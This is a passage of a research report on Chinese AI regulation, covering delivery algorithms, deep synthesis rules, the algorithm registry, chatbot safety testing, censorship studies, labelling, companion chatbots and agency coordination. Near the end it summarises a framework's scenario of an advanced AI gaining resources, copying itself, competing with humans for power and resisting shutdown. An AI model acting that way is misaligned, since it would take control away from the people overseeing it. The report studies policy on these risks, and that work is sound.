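Strikes also put pressure on officials. China Labour Bulletin, which tracks labour disputes, counted ten strikes by food delivery riders in 2017 and at least 45 in 2019, according to Chuang. Police often detained the leaders. Early in 2021, shortly after an Ele.me rider set himself on fire over unpaid wages, they arrested a prominent labour organiser. The Party forbids independent unions and closely watches looser workers' associations, according to Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *In China, delivery workers struggle against a rigged system*. Workers thus gained a protection from the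 companies but no right to organise to enforce it. Both the protection and the restrictions on organising served social stability, because the first reduced the workers' grievance and the second stopped them from acting on it together.

The companies changed their software. In July 2022 an engineering manager at one of them told Sheehan that adjusting the delivery algorithm had been a top priority. Meituan later stated in its registry filing that its system calculates four delivery times and gives the rider the longest. That is the company's own description, and getting the longest time doesn't help riders much if all four are short. Sheehan found only anecdotal evidence about conditions afterwards, which suggested that the work was still exhausting and insecure.

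### How "deepfake" became "deep synthesis"

The second set of rules also grew out of concern about online content. In February 2019 a user-made video that put one actress's face on another's body spread quickly in China. Within two months legislators had proposed banning the use of information technology to forge a person's likeness. That August the face-swapping app Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days. In November the CAC and two other agencies banned the use of deep learning to create fake news and required labels on false video and audio. Sheehan considers these rules a hurried response to Zao and vague about what companies had to label.

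Tencent, which owned a streaming service, a film studio and a large games business, had much to lose from a stricter law. In a May 2020 report, its policy institute called "deepfake" an "amateur and unscientific" name for all AI-generated media and proposed "deep synthesis" instead. The institute acknowledged the dangers of fraud and misinformation but advised governments not to rush.

No Chinese state media outlet had used the term "deep synthesis" before Tencent's report. The CAC used it in the title of its January 2022 draft, which never mentioned "deepfake". Given the timing, Tencent very likely influenced the wording, though Sheehan could not establish how the term reached the drafters.

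Tencent's success in getting a milder name adopted may also have widened the rule. The company had listed many harmless uses of the technology to show how narrow the word "deepfake" was, and the CAC adopted a similarly broad definition that covers written text, music, virtual scenes and even image restoration. Regulators may have planned this breadth anyway.

The CAC, the industry ministry and the police ministry signed the rules on 25 November 2022, and they took effect the following January. The final text, in AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), sets out what a provider must do at each stage:

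- Before someone publishes anything, the provider must verify the person's real identity, for example through a phone or identity card number.
- If a tool edits faces or voices, the provider must prompt the user to tell the person shown and get that person's consent. It does not have to check that the user did so.
- The provider must review both what users enter and what the system produces, and report illegal material.
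- It must mark all output in a way that doesn't interfere with its use. Material that might mislead the public, such as a cloned voice or a swapped face, also needs a visible label, which nobody may remove.
- If someone uses the service to spread false information, the provider must act to correct the rumour and inform the authorities.

The labeling and consent requirements protect people such as an actress whose face is used in a video without her permission. The identity checks and reporting requirements help police find whoever made the video, but they would equally help police find someone who made a satirical video of an official. The rules' definition of deep synthesis also included question-and-answer dialogues, so they technically covered ChatGPT, which OpenAI released five days after the rules were signed. The CAC soon decided that chatbots needed separate rules.

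### The algorithm registry

Both sets of rules require companies to register certain algorithms with the CAC if the services using them have "public opinion properties" or the capacity for "social mobilization". The CAC had already applied this test to new technology in online news in 2017. It defined the terms a year later, and DigiChina's *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China* (2018) translates the definition. The definition covers forums, blogs, chat rooms, messaging groups, short videos and live streams, along with any other service that lets the public express opinions or could incite people to "engage in specific activities".

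The 2018 rules required such services to assess their own security and send the report to the CAC and the police. The services had to describe how they verified users' identities, kept records of what people posted, and helped the police and state security. They also had to assess the "risk of losing control over social mobilization". The China Media Project saw the rules as an attempt to prepare for shocks from new technology.

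Companies registered algorithms for much more than news and chat. The early filings included an app that recommended parenting advice, and Meituan and Ele.me registered their delivery algorithms, even though delivery times have little to do with public opinion. The vague test probably encouraged cautious companies to register whenever they were unsure.

Under the 2022 rules, a company must file within ten working days of starting a service. The filing includes the company's name, the algorithm's type and use, a self-assessment and a summary for the public. If the papers are complete, the CAC has 30 working days to issue a number, which the company must display. In *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, Sheehan and Du (2022) studied the registry's user manual and found that the CAC asked for more than the rules mention. Companies had to name each training dataset and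 its source, and state whether the algorithm processed biometric or other personal information.

*Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) found separate self-assessment forms for seven categories of algorithm. A company that uses an algorithm to schedule workers must explain how it evaluates the algorithm's decisions, while one that recommends videos must describe how it keeps content varied. Both must describe how they protect users' rights. Companies also report how many monthly users they have and how they protect young people.

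The public learns little from these filings. Weibo's public entry describes its trending score as the sum of searches, discussion and sharing, multiplied by an "interaction rate". An outsider could have guessed most of this. The CAC publishes the entries in batches as Word documents, with no way to search them all at once.

The registry gives the state more information, but mainly about companies rather than about how their algorithms behave. Officials learn who runs a service, what data went into it and whom to call when something goes wrong. Sheehan and Du found no sign that companies had to hand over their code. Officials may not have understood the code, since ByteDance staff reportedly had to explain their algorithms to the CAC in metaphors and simple language. Drawing on interviews with Chinese lawyers, the pseudonymous analyst Bit Wise concluded in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*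 that the original type of filing was largely a formality.

Under the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, companies could file after launch, so Pi and colleagues' description of the registry as approval before a product reaches the market does not fit those rules well. It fits later practice better, when the CAC began testing generative AI models before their release. The registry grew quickly as a result, and by November 2025 it contained 5,822 algorithms from 3,787 organisations, with generative AI making up nearly 88 per cent of the entries. Officials also use the registry to promote the industry, and Shenzhen has offered companies up to one million yuan for each registered algorithm.

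The idea for a registry had at least two possible sources. Liu Deliang, a legal scholar, called for one in 2016 after the Baidu scandal, so that the public and regulators could tell whether a company had altered search results for money. During the CAC's consultations, another expert pointed to a directory of algorithms used by New York City's agencies. New York listed the government's algorithms so that citizens could examine them. The CAC's registry covers companies, so a Chinese citizen can look up who runs Weibo's trending list but not who runs the face-matching software used by local police.

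### Why the CAC prevailed

In January 2022, Sheehan compared the CAC's rules, CAICT's certificates and the science ministry's ethics principles. The three differed most in the consequences for companies that didn't cooperate.

| Body | Main tool | What a company risked by ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| CAC | Binding rules for online algorithms | Orders to change a service, a suspension or a fine |
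| CAICT | Tests and certificates for "trustworthy" AI | No certificate to show to customers |
| Science ministry | Ethics principles and internal review committees | No penalty under the principles |

Sheehan thought the CAC was clearly in the strongest position. Its rules were the most developed, it had the most political weight, and binding rules suited a leadership that was tightening its control of technology companies. The industry ministry's leaders had not yet issued a policy on trustworthy AI, so CAICT's certificates were still largely a think tank's project.

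The CAC had also chosen a problem it was well placed to solve, since recommendation feeds are online services and it already had the staff, powers and years of experience to deal with those. The science ministry, by contrast, was trying to guide all AI research, a much larger field. By 2020 the CAC had made itself the main regulator for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and the Central Committee's programme then put both on the national agenda.

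The CAC still needed the other two bodies. It could require a company to explain an algorithm, but CAICT, which had already done technical work for the CAC in 2019, would probably have to supply the tests for a good explanation. Ethics committees inside companies might notice problems that an internet regulator would miss. Sheehan also expected the CAC's advantage to shrink as AI spread to cars and hospitals, where the industry ministry might take over.

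## Testing and registering generative AI, 2023 to 2026

The CAC's rules on synthetic media technically covered chatbots, but in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared, the agency published a separate draft for generative AI. It took comments for a month and issued the final measures on 10 July with six other agencies, including the planning commission, the science and industry ministries and the police. The measures took effect on 15 August. In the final version, the regulators dropped several demands that no chatbot could meet, but kept the political restrictions and in places extended them.

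### What changed between April and August 2023

The comparison below uses English translations of the draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023), and the final text, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (AGORA, 2023).

| Subject | April draft | Final measures |
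|---|---|---|
| Use inside companies and universities | Not clearly exempt | Exempt if they offer no service to the public |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Accuracy of answers | Answers must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make them more accurate and reliable |
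| Forbidden answers | Filter them, and retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop and remove them, correct the model and report to the authorities; no deadline |
| Security assessment | All public services, before launch | Services with "public opinion properties" or the capacity for "social mobilization" |
| User profiles | No profiling based on what users type | No such ban, but no unnecessary collection of personal information |
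| Users' real names | Required | Not mentioned |
| Fines in the measures themselves | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |

The changes on accuracy mattered a great deal to developers. A language model composes answers from patterns in large amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and sometimes states falsehoods fluently, so almost any chatbot would have broken the draft rules almost immediately. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, describe the revision as a move from judging outcomes to judging conduct. A company whose chatbot gives a false answer can now defend itself by showing what it did to prevent the error.

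The exemption for internal use was also valuable because it lets a bank, for example, build an assistant for its own staff without going through the CAC. The earlier rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media had no such exemption, according to Sun and Zeng.

Other concessions were smaller than they appeared. The regulators dropped the draft's real-name requirement, but the Cybersecurity Law it was based on remained in force, and the synthetic media rules also required identity checks. They removed the fines specific to these rules but kept the power to suspend a service, and they can still punish companies under the laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. The narrower security assessment depends on the same vague test as the algorithm registry. Eleven companies had completed filings by 4 September 2023, and Sun and Zeng could not tell whether all of them had needed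 to.

The regulators loosened some of the political restrictions in Article 4 and tightened others. The draft banned content that "may upset economic order or social order", which could have covered accurate news of a bank's losses. The regulators dropped that phrase and tied the list of banned content to existing laws and administrative regulations. But they added bans on content that harms the nation's image or "social stability", and applied the article to people who use generative AI as well as to companies that provide it.

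The final rules gave providers a new duty to monitor their users. Under the draft, a company that caught someone using its product illegally had to suspend or end the service. As a concession to companies, the final version lets them start with a warning, but it is worse for users because companies must also keep records and report the user to the authorities.

Sun and Zeng attribute several of the changes to comments from companies and lawyers. They name Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime, Yitu, Megvii and CloudWalk, along with research institutes linked to the industry ministry and other authorities. The revisions match what the industry wanted, though this does not show which company won which change. SenseTime, Yitu, Megvii and CloudWalk sold to the police but evidently still objected to strict rules on their other products. The US had put all four on its sanctions list over Xinjiang, the first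 three in 2019 and CloudWalk in 2020.

Other ministries also had reasons to press for changes. The final text has new or longer articles promoting innovation, chips, shared computing power and public datasets, and Sun and Zeng expect the science ministry, the industry ministry and the planning commission to carry out this work. The law firm Zhong Lun, in *Comparative Analysis of China's New Generative AI Regulations*, also found the final version more tolerant of immature services. The CAC approved it internally on 23 May, 13 days after the consultation closed, which suggests the agency did not resist the main concessions for long.

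OpenAI did not accept registrations from China, but sellers on the shopping site Taobao offered ChatGPT logins soon after its release. One addition, Article 20, lets the CAC ask other agencies to take "technical measures" against foreign services that break Chinese rules, which in practice means blocking them.

### Preparing a chatbot for release

The measures require a start-up that has trained its own language model and wants to offer the public a chatbot in Chinese and English to prevent forbidden content. They don't specify how to check that it has done so. For that, the start-up needs a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) translates the standard in full.

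The "T" in the number means that the standard is recommended, not mandatory. But its introduction lists supporting filing and registration among its purposes, so a company that ignores it will struggle to show that its chatbot is ready. A research institute of the police ministry helped draft the standard, as did large developers that must pass the test along with their smaller competitors, including Baidu, DeepSeek and the cloud businesses of Alibaba and Huawei.

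The standard has a list of 31 risks, which the start-up has to use at almost every stage.

| Group of risks | Number of types | Minimum keywords for each type | Minimum test questions for each type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | 200 | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 100 | 50 |
| Commercial violations, such as copyright infringement | 5 | None set | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | None set | 20 |
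| Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services, such as medicine | 2 | None set | 20 |

The first group includes political offences, such as subversion, separatism, harm to the national image and "undermining national unity and social stability", as well as terrorism, pornography, and false and harmful information. Most of the 31 types would be familiar to a regulator in a democracy, but the drafters set the highest minimum number of keywords for this first group.

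The start-up begins with its training data. Before collecting text from a source, such as an online forum, it must check a random sample. If more than 5 per cent of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy", it can't use that source. The start-up must repeat the check after collecting the data. It may use foreign sources but must combine them "reasonably" with domestic ones, and the drafters set no ratio.

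The company then filters everything it has kept. To test the result, staff read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96 per cent of them must contain none of the listed risks. Software checks at least a tenth of the whole collection, and at least 98 per cent of that sample must pass. The company also needs consent or another legal basis to use personal information in the data.

The start-up needs a filter list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated at least once a week. The minimums in the table add up to 2,500, so the start-up chooses most of the keywords itself. Later it will use keywords or classification software to check what users type. The same name can appear in a history lesson and a call to protest, so the standard also provides for classification models, which sort whole passages by type of risk.

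During training, the company can use examples of good and bad answers to teach the model what to avoid. If it does, a second person must review every safety example. The drafters also tell companies to treat the safety of the model's output before any later processing as one of the main measures of quality during training, so relying only on a filter in the app would not be enough.

The start-up must then prepare a bank of at least 2,000 questions designed to draw out forbidden or harmful answers, covering all 31 risks and both of the chatbot's languages, and update it at least monthly. It draws at least 1,000 questions from the bank and has people judge the chatbot's answers, then draws at least 1,000 and has software judge the answers. In each test, at least 90 per cent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

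That leaves more room for error than Article 4 of the measures does. If the bank has 2,000 questions and only the minimum 50 on the type of risk that includes social stability, a random draw of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. The chatbot could get all 25 wrong and still pass if it did well on the rest. Those answers would still violate the measures, which ban them however rarely they occur.

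A separate test deals with refusals. The start-up writes at least 500 questions that its chatbot should refuse, covering the first two groups of risks. It also writes at least 500 that the chatbot should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". It then tests the chatbot on at least 300 questions from each set. If it uses 300 from each, the chatbot must refuse at least 285 from the first set and no more than 15 from the second.

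Without the second limit, a cautious company might train its chatbot to change the subject whenever someone mentions Chinese politics. Under the test, the chatbot should refuse to write a leaflet calling for the overthrow of the government, but it should explain how the legislature passes a law. The drafters did not list forbidden names or events, so the company must work out for itself whether the chatbot should refuse a question about the Tiananmen protests of 1989 or give an answer that officials will accept.

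The 5 per cent limit on data sources and the 90 per cent pass mark are in the main text, while the size of the keyword list, the question banks and the refusal rates are only in an appendix of reference methods. CSET doubts how far anyone can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and often release new models.

### Filing, registration and what follows

After completing its tests, the start-up applies to the CAC through the local internet regulator. Because it trained its own model, it needs a national filing (*bei'an*). A company that connects its app to a model already on file needs only a local registration (*dengji*). In both cases, the product must display the model's name and number where users can see them.

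The start-up may wait about two months. Beijing officials reported in February 2026 that they had cut the average filing time to two months by guiding companies individually, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Beijing had filed 216 models by then, more than any other place in China. The city competes for AI companies, so it has an interest in helping them complete the process, and its officials presented the number of filings as an achievement.

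After launch, the company must watch for misuse, employ enough monitoring staff for the size of the service and test again after important updates. It must suspend users who repeatedly enter forbidden material, under rules it announces in advance. Users must also be able to stop the company from training on their conversations, in no more than four clicks if the option is in a menu.

The CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reports that 1,245 generative AI services had completed national filing and 955 applications had completed local registration by 31 October 2026. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives totals of 748 and 435 for the end of 2025. Local registrations more than doubled in ten months, which fits a market where many companies build products on a smaller number of models. The CAC keeps these lists separately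 from the algorithm registry, so their totals can't be added together.

Foreign companies can also file. In November 2026 Apple completed a filing to extend Apple Intelligence features to tablets and laptops in China, according to a headline on the business news site Yicai. The CAC's announcement doesn't include how many applicants failed or withdrew, so the total is a poor measure of how strict the tests are.

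### Enforcement against unfiled and unlabelled services

In April 2026, the CAC began a national campaign against the misuse of AI. Officials looked for unfiled models, weak content filters, missing labels and "data poisoning" (planting material that distorts what a model learns). In the first phase, they took action against more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). They also removed more than six million pieces of content and nine open-source datasets.

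The number of products was more than six times the number of services that had filed or registered by October. Many of the products may have broken other rules or had no duty to file, but the gap suggests that a large part of the market had operated outside the system. App stores now do some of the checking. Huawei's store, for example, added a special review of filings and labels.

Xinhua's *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026) describes two penalty cases from September 2026. A company in Sichuan ran a small program inside the messaging app WeChat that produced text and images without labels, and had not met the requirements for a security assessment. Officials ordered the program offline. A company in Jiangsu ran two websites that passed users' questions to several large models, also without an assessment. Officials warned the company and ordered it to correct the problem and deal strictly with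 the staff responsible.

Neither report mentions a fine or a particular forbidden answer. Officials punished the companies for missing procedures and described the danger only as a "content security risk". A missing procedure is easier to prove than an illegal answer, since a chatbot can answer the same question differently the next day.

The campaign's second phase focused on how people use AI. In People's Daily Online's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), the CAC listed false information, violent and vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors. According to Xinhua's report on the first phase, the campaign would also act against paid commenters who pose as ordinary users. Much of this protects the public from fraud and abuse, but officials can most easily stretch the "false information" category, because it may include true reports that the authorities have denied.

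The police also inspect services, even after the CAC has accepted a filing. In December 2026 the police ministry's cyber security bureau published findings from a year of inspections, reported by National Business Daily in *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (2026). The bureau called filing an entry procedure and "not proof of safety". It said companies that build on another company's filed model still need their own registration and assessment. It also found that some companies had bought security equipment and never used it, or had written rules that nobody followed.

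The bureau also found that most operators still focused their protective work on making models "say fewer wrong things" and had little verifiable control over where data went or how people used the output. The bureau published no figures and has its own interest in a larger role. Still, it is notable that a police agency thought companies were concentrating too narrowly on what chatbots say. The companies' priorities were reasonable, given that the standard tests for forbidden answers in such detail.

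### Measuring political censorship in the models

The refusal tests reward companies for blocking some political questions and answering others acceptably, so counting only refusals misses part of the censorship. Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu examined both refusals and the accuracy of answers in *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026).

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics, in both Chinese and English, to four Chinese models (Baichuan, ChatGLM, DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot) and five American ones from the GPT and Llama families. DeepSeek refused 36 per cent of the questions and Ernie Bot 32 per cent, while the GPT and Llama models refused fewer than 3 per cent. When the Chinese models answered, their replies tended to be shorter and were more often inaccurate.

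The models differ greatly, but these numbers don't directly measure the effect of the 2023 measures. A Chinese model might avoid a subject because its developer trained it to, or it might know little about the subject because censors had removed most Chinese writing on it from the internet years before anyone collected the training data.

Comparing answers in the two languages helps to separate these explanations. English writing on Chinese politics is much less censored, so a model that had merely learned from censored Chinese text should answer far more freely in English. But the Chinese models still censored more than the American ones when the questions were in English. The most likely reason is that developers deliberately chose to censor, though the comparison can't show whether a developer was following a written rule, an informal instruction or its own sense of caution.

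The effects of regulation and training data are also hard to separate because the regulators now control the data. Under the 2025 standard, a company must reject sources with too much forbidden material and filter the rest before training, so a model may lack information because of the rules. Comparing a developer's base model with the version tuned for conversation could show how much the tuning adds, but the base model would already reflect the filtering.

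Some Chinese models can also be tested outside the company's own app. DeepSeek and several other Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can run a copy. Doing so avoids the app's keyword filter and monitoring staff, leaving only what the developer put into the model through its choice of data and its training.

Quite a lot of the censorship remains when DeepSeek's models are run outside its app. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained further to answer questions the original avoided, which would have been unnecessary if the censorship had been only in the app. Later that year the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models and found that they repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives about four times as often as the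 American models in the comparison. The centre chose the narratives itself and belongs to a government that competes with China in AI, so the finding that DeepSeek's models repeated them more often is more reliable than the exact ratio.

Downloaded models are thus less restricted than the same models in a Chinese app, but they are still censored. They are also easier to change, as Perplexity showed. Developers have released many newer models since these tests, so the 2025 refusal rates may no longer hold. The Chinese standard still requires models to refuse at least 95 per cent of one set of questions and at most 5 per cent of the other.

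### Labels on AI-generated material

From 2025 the CAC also turned to problems less connected to politics. New measures that took effect that September made the general labelling duty in the synthetic media rules more precise. As the Sichuan case shows, a provider must put a visible label on generated content, including files that users export, and a hidden label in the metadata, the descriptive information stored with a file. The hidden label records that the content is AI-generated, which provider's service produced it, and an item number.

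The visible label warns a viewer that a politician's speech or a relative's voice may be fake. The hidden label remains when a user crops out the visible one, unless someone also strips the metadata. Officials can also start from the hidden label when tracing a video, since it contains a code identifying the provider, a company that keeps records and must cooperate with inspections.

The labelling measures deal with the origin of content and add no clause on social stability. Forbidden content remains illegal even when labelled, so a correctly labelled satirical video can still break Article 4 of the generative AI measures.

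### Companion chatbots

The CAC also regulated AI companion services, which play the part of a friend or partner. It published draft rules in December 2025 and issued the final measures with four other departments on 10 April 2026. The measures came into force in July, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026).

The draft covered AI that imitates human personality and engages people emotionally through text, images, sound or video. Its drafters were worried about addiction, self-harm and illegal content. Providers would have to look for signs of harmful use and step in. If a user appeared to be at risk of self-harm, a human operator would have to take over the conversation. Providers would also need the user's explicit consent before training on these conversations, which is stricter than the general standard, where an opt-out is enough.

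The final measures prohibit companies from giving users' interaction data to third parties, as GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026) reported. People tell such a service things they might not tell a doctor, so the rule could matter a lot. The rule is in tension with the duty to detect distress, because a company can only notice that a user is in danger by analysing private conversations.

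Companion services are also subject to political control. The December draft prohibited content harmful to national interests or social order and called for training data that reflected socialist core values and traditional Chinese culture. The general measures apply as well, because a companion chatbot generates content for the public. Yet most of the draft's new provisions concerned dependence and mental health, including a requirement that a human respond to a suicidal user. That requirement is hard to explain if every Chinese AI rule is a tool of political control.

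Companion services had begun to appear in the CAC's filing figures by October 2026, with one among the 133 services that completed filing in September and October.

### Loss of control and AI agents

The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 goes furthest beyond the problems of news feeds, covering risks from faulty models and stolen data to the use of AI in making weapons. China's national internet emergency centre led the drafting under the CAC's guidance and published the framework, which is not legally binding, in September 2025.

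The framework treats loss of human control over advanced AI as a serious possibility. It describes a future system that gains resources on its own, copies itself and competes with humans for power. Its remedies include keeping people in charge of important decisions and making sure they can stop a system. The expert committee had called for the right to stop an AI system in 2021, but it was thinking mainly of a person using a product, while the framework also covers a system that might resist being stopped.

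Companies have a much stronger incentive to prevent forbidden answers than to prepare for a model that evades human control. A start-up applying for a filing has numerical targets for refusals and risky answers. Under the 2025 standard, it should also check its model for hidden backdoors and guard against attacks, but none of the 31 risks concerns loss of human control. An official would have to turn the framework's advice into a rule or a test before holding a company to it.

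The gap matters more in practice with AI agents, because they act as well as write. An agent can book a journey, move money or change files, and it may do something harmful while producing harmless text. Chinese authorities addressed agents in 2026 in opinions, a form of policy guidance that ranks below departmental rules. The binding measures, including their stability clause, still apply when an agent generates content for the public. Officials had already dealt with agents, among other products, in the April campaign.

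The law firm Han Kun concluded in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (April 2026) that China's system of AI regulation had largely taken shape. This is fair for chatbots, because a company can find out which tests to run, where to file and what to label. But regulators still rely on rules written mainly for content to govern agents, and work on a general AI law continues.

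## Who coordinates AI policy since 2023, and for which economic and security goals

In March 2023, the Party put a new commission in charge of science policy and made the science ministry its office. At about the same time, the leadership reportedly asked the planning commission to coordinate AI policy across the government. The science ministry had held that coordinating role since 2017 and was already losing it when it co-signed the CAC's chatbot rules in July 2023.

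### What the science ministry gained and lost

The Party formed the Central Science and Technology Commission from several older coordinating groups, including the one that the State Council had put in charge of the 2017 AI plan. Those groups mostly brought ministries together, while the commission can make policy and issue documents in its own name, as Naughton, Cheung and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reorganization of China's Science and Technology System*. The commission answers to the Party, which thereby replaced the State Council as the main designer of science policy.

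Naughton and colleagues expected Xi Jinping to chair the science commission, and for more than a year the Party didn't reveal who did. Zheng reports in *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology body* that Xinhua described Ding Xuexiang as the commission's head in a June 2024 report on a science conference. The Party still had not published the other members' names when Cheung (2025) wrote *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development*. Cheung learned from a Beijing city office's annual summary that the commission had held three full meetings by early 2024.

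The science ministry's new position gives it more weight with other agencies. MacroPolo's *The Technocracy* (2024), an analysis of the reform, argues that these agencies will read anything the ministry issues as the wish of the Politburo Standing Committee. The ministry's 2017 coordinating office did not have this authority. By the end of 2024, the science commission had worked through the ministry to make the industry ministry, the environment ministry and the Chinese Academy of Engineering accept the commission's oversight of major research projects. Agencies that want central research money now have to fit their projects to the Party's priorities.

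But the ministry also had to give up much of its day-to-day work.

| What the science ministry gave up | Who took it over |
|---|---|
| Oversight of high-technology zones and technology marketplaces | Industry ministry |
| Two centres that managed high-tech and environmental research projects | National Natural Science Foundation |
| Medical research planning and a biotechnology centre | Health authorities |
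| Farm research planning and a rural technology centre | Ministry of Agriculture |
| Programmes to attract foreign scientists | Ministry of Human Resources |

The ministry's biggest loss was the zones. In 2020 the 169 zones produced 13.3 per cent of China's economic output, and their companies accounted for 49 per cent of corporate research spending. The larger of the two centres that went to the foundation had managed about 13.3 billion yuan in 2022. Naughton and colleagues see the transfer as a tacit admission that ministry officials had kept interfering in grants to help favoured researchers, five years after they were told to stop in an earlier reform. The ministry still oversees the foundation, so it kept some influence over that money.

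According to Cheung, the arrangement raised the science ministry's political standing but reduced its budget and responsibilities. The ministry still helps choose and fund national AI research, but it has had less to do with regulation since 2023, and the industry ministry has taken the lead on ethics review. People in China have told Sheehan that the science ministry is now supposed to be "the OSTP of China", a reference to the White House office that advises the American president on science.

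### The planning commission's unannounced role

According to Sheehan, ChatGPT alarmed China's leaders because it exposed a wide gap between American and Chinese AI. After cracking down on the country's technology companies from 2020 to 2022, the leaders reconsidered how to balance control with encouragement and apparently asked the planning commission to coordinate AI policy. Sheehan has heard that one of the commission's vice-chairs leads a cross-government working group, but he could not confirm this.

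The planning commission was a plausible choice. It has a large say over investment, attracts ambitious officials and was already building national computing infrastructure.

The signatures on AI rules offer some support for Sheehan's account. He points out that since mid-2023 the planning commission has been listed second on key regulations, after the CAC. Its position is weak evidence, because official lists normally put it ahead of the ministries of education, science, industry and public security. Its signature is stronger evidence, because it had not signed the earlier rules on recommendation algorithms or synthetic media. But it did not sign the 2025 measures on labelling AI content.

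The clearest evidence is a public document from August 2025, the State Council's opinions on AI Plus, a programme to spread AI through the economy and government. In it, the State Council (2025) told the planning commission to "strengthen overall coordination". In July 2026 the commission and other departments issued an action plan for international cooperation on AI, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). The officials who have promised an AI law also come from the commission. It therefore certainly coordinates AI Plus and probably much more. The evidence that it took on the wider role as early as 2023 comes mainly from Sheehan's contacts and the signatures.

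The planning commission also gained influence over data through the National Data Administration, which was created under it in 2023 and took over some of the CAC's powers. The CAC had concentrated on restricting the use of data, while the new agency is supposed to build a national market for it. Sheehan suggests that the choice of a CAC official as the agency's first director may have been a political compromise. Companies resisted early attempts to list the data they hold, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a 2026 analysis written for American negotiators.

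### Who leads, signs and pays

By late 2026 several agencies had a lead role in some part of AI policy.

| Task | Who leads | What the lead agency controls |
|---|---|---|
| National research priorities | Science commission, through the science ministry | Central research money |
| AI Plus | Planning commission | Coordination of ministries and provinces; a say over investment |
| Rules for online AI services | CAC | Filings, inspections and suspensions |
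| AI in industry; ethics review | Industry ministry | Industrial standards and the high-technology zones |
| AI at central state companies | State-owned assets commission | Supervision of the companies |
| Security review of foreign purchases | An office inside the planning commission | Power to block or undo a sale |
| International talks | Foreign ministry | Negotiation, but not the domestic agencies |

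Some documents fall under the responsibilities of several agencies. For example, the CAC, the planning commission and the industry ministry jointly issued the 2026 opinions on AI agents. The CAC had a reason to sign because agents produce content, the planning commission because AI Plus promotes them, and the industry ministry because agents need technical standards to work together.

The agencies also answer to different leaders. Cai Qi oversees the CAC, and Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing oversees the industry ministry and the state companies. Ding Xuexiang formally supervises the planning commission and chairs the science commission, which makes him the most important link between economic planning and research. But He Lifeng, another vice premier, ran the planning commission until 2022, and his protégé Zheng Shanjie runs it now. Sheehan says he does not know what these overlapping ties mean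 in practice.

### How well the agencies work together

The case for strong coordination rests on the science commission's authority and on how quickly officials acted on the State Council's AI Plus programme. Within about ten days of its publication, the planning commission and the National Energy Administration had issued a plan for AI in energy. A few days later, a vice minister of industry announced plans for manufacturing, as Hope (2025) reports in *'AI +' Initiatives Multiply After Years of Experimentation*. In February 2026, the head of the state-owned assets commission told central state companies to become key providers of computing for AI, according to China Daily's *AI sector urged to better serve overall development* (2026).

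The release of many plans in a short time is only limited evidence of coordination, because each agency can write one without giving anything up. Coordination is harder when agencies have to share authority or refrain from spending. At a briefing in August 2025, Zhang Kailin of the planning commission promised to "resolutely avoid disorderly competition" between provinces investing in AI, as Fortune (2025) reported. In May 2026 Ding Xuexiang was still calling for stronger central planning of the national computing network, according to Caixin Global (2026). Such calls can be routine, since Chinese leaders ask for better planning in many fields, but Ding's is harder to dismiss because it concerned a specific project that his own agencies had been building for years.

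Asia Society describes China's AI governance as "fragmented by design". In its account, Xi has divided the work among senior leaders rather than putting one of them in charge of all of AI. The agencies check one another, but none has both the expertise to judge the dangers of the most advanced models and authority over all the fields those dangers affect. If a Chinese laboratory found that its new model could help someone design a biological weapon, a research institute could test the model, the CAC could suspend a public service based on it, and the police could investigate anyone who misused it. But no agency is specifically responsible for deciding whether the model is too dangerous to release.

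The China AI Safety and Development Association has not filled this gap. In 2024 the Biden administration was preparing the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes, which are mostly government bodies that study and test advanced models. Foreign contacts told China that it would need its own institute to be considered for an invitation. According to Sheehan, Chinese agencies then spent months debating the idea and competing for control of the new body. They settled on an association of existing institutions, which debuted around the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

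The association's members include the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a Tsinghua University institute and two think tanks linked to the industry ministry. Xue Lan, the chair of the 2019 expert committee, is among its senior backers. The association does not test models, although several of its members do. It is not formally part of the government, but Sheehan and others have heard that it comes under the planning commission. If so, the commission gained a network of experts rather than a regulator. Sheehan can't tell whether the association has any power beyond that of its members.

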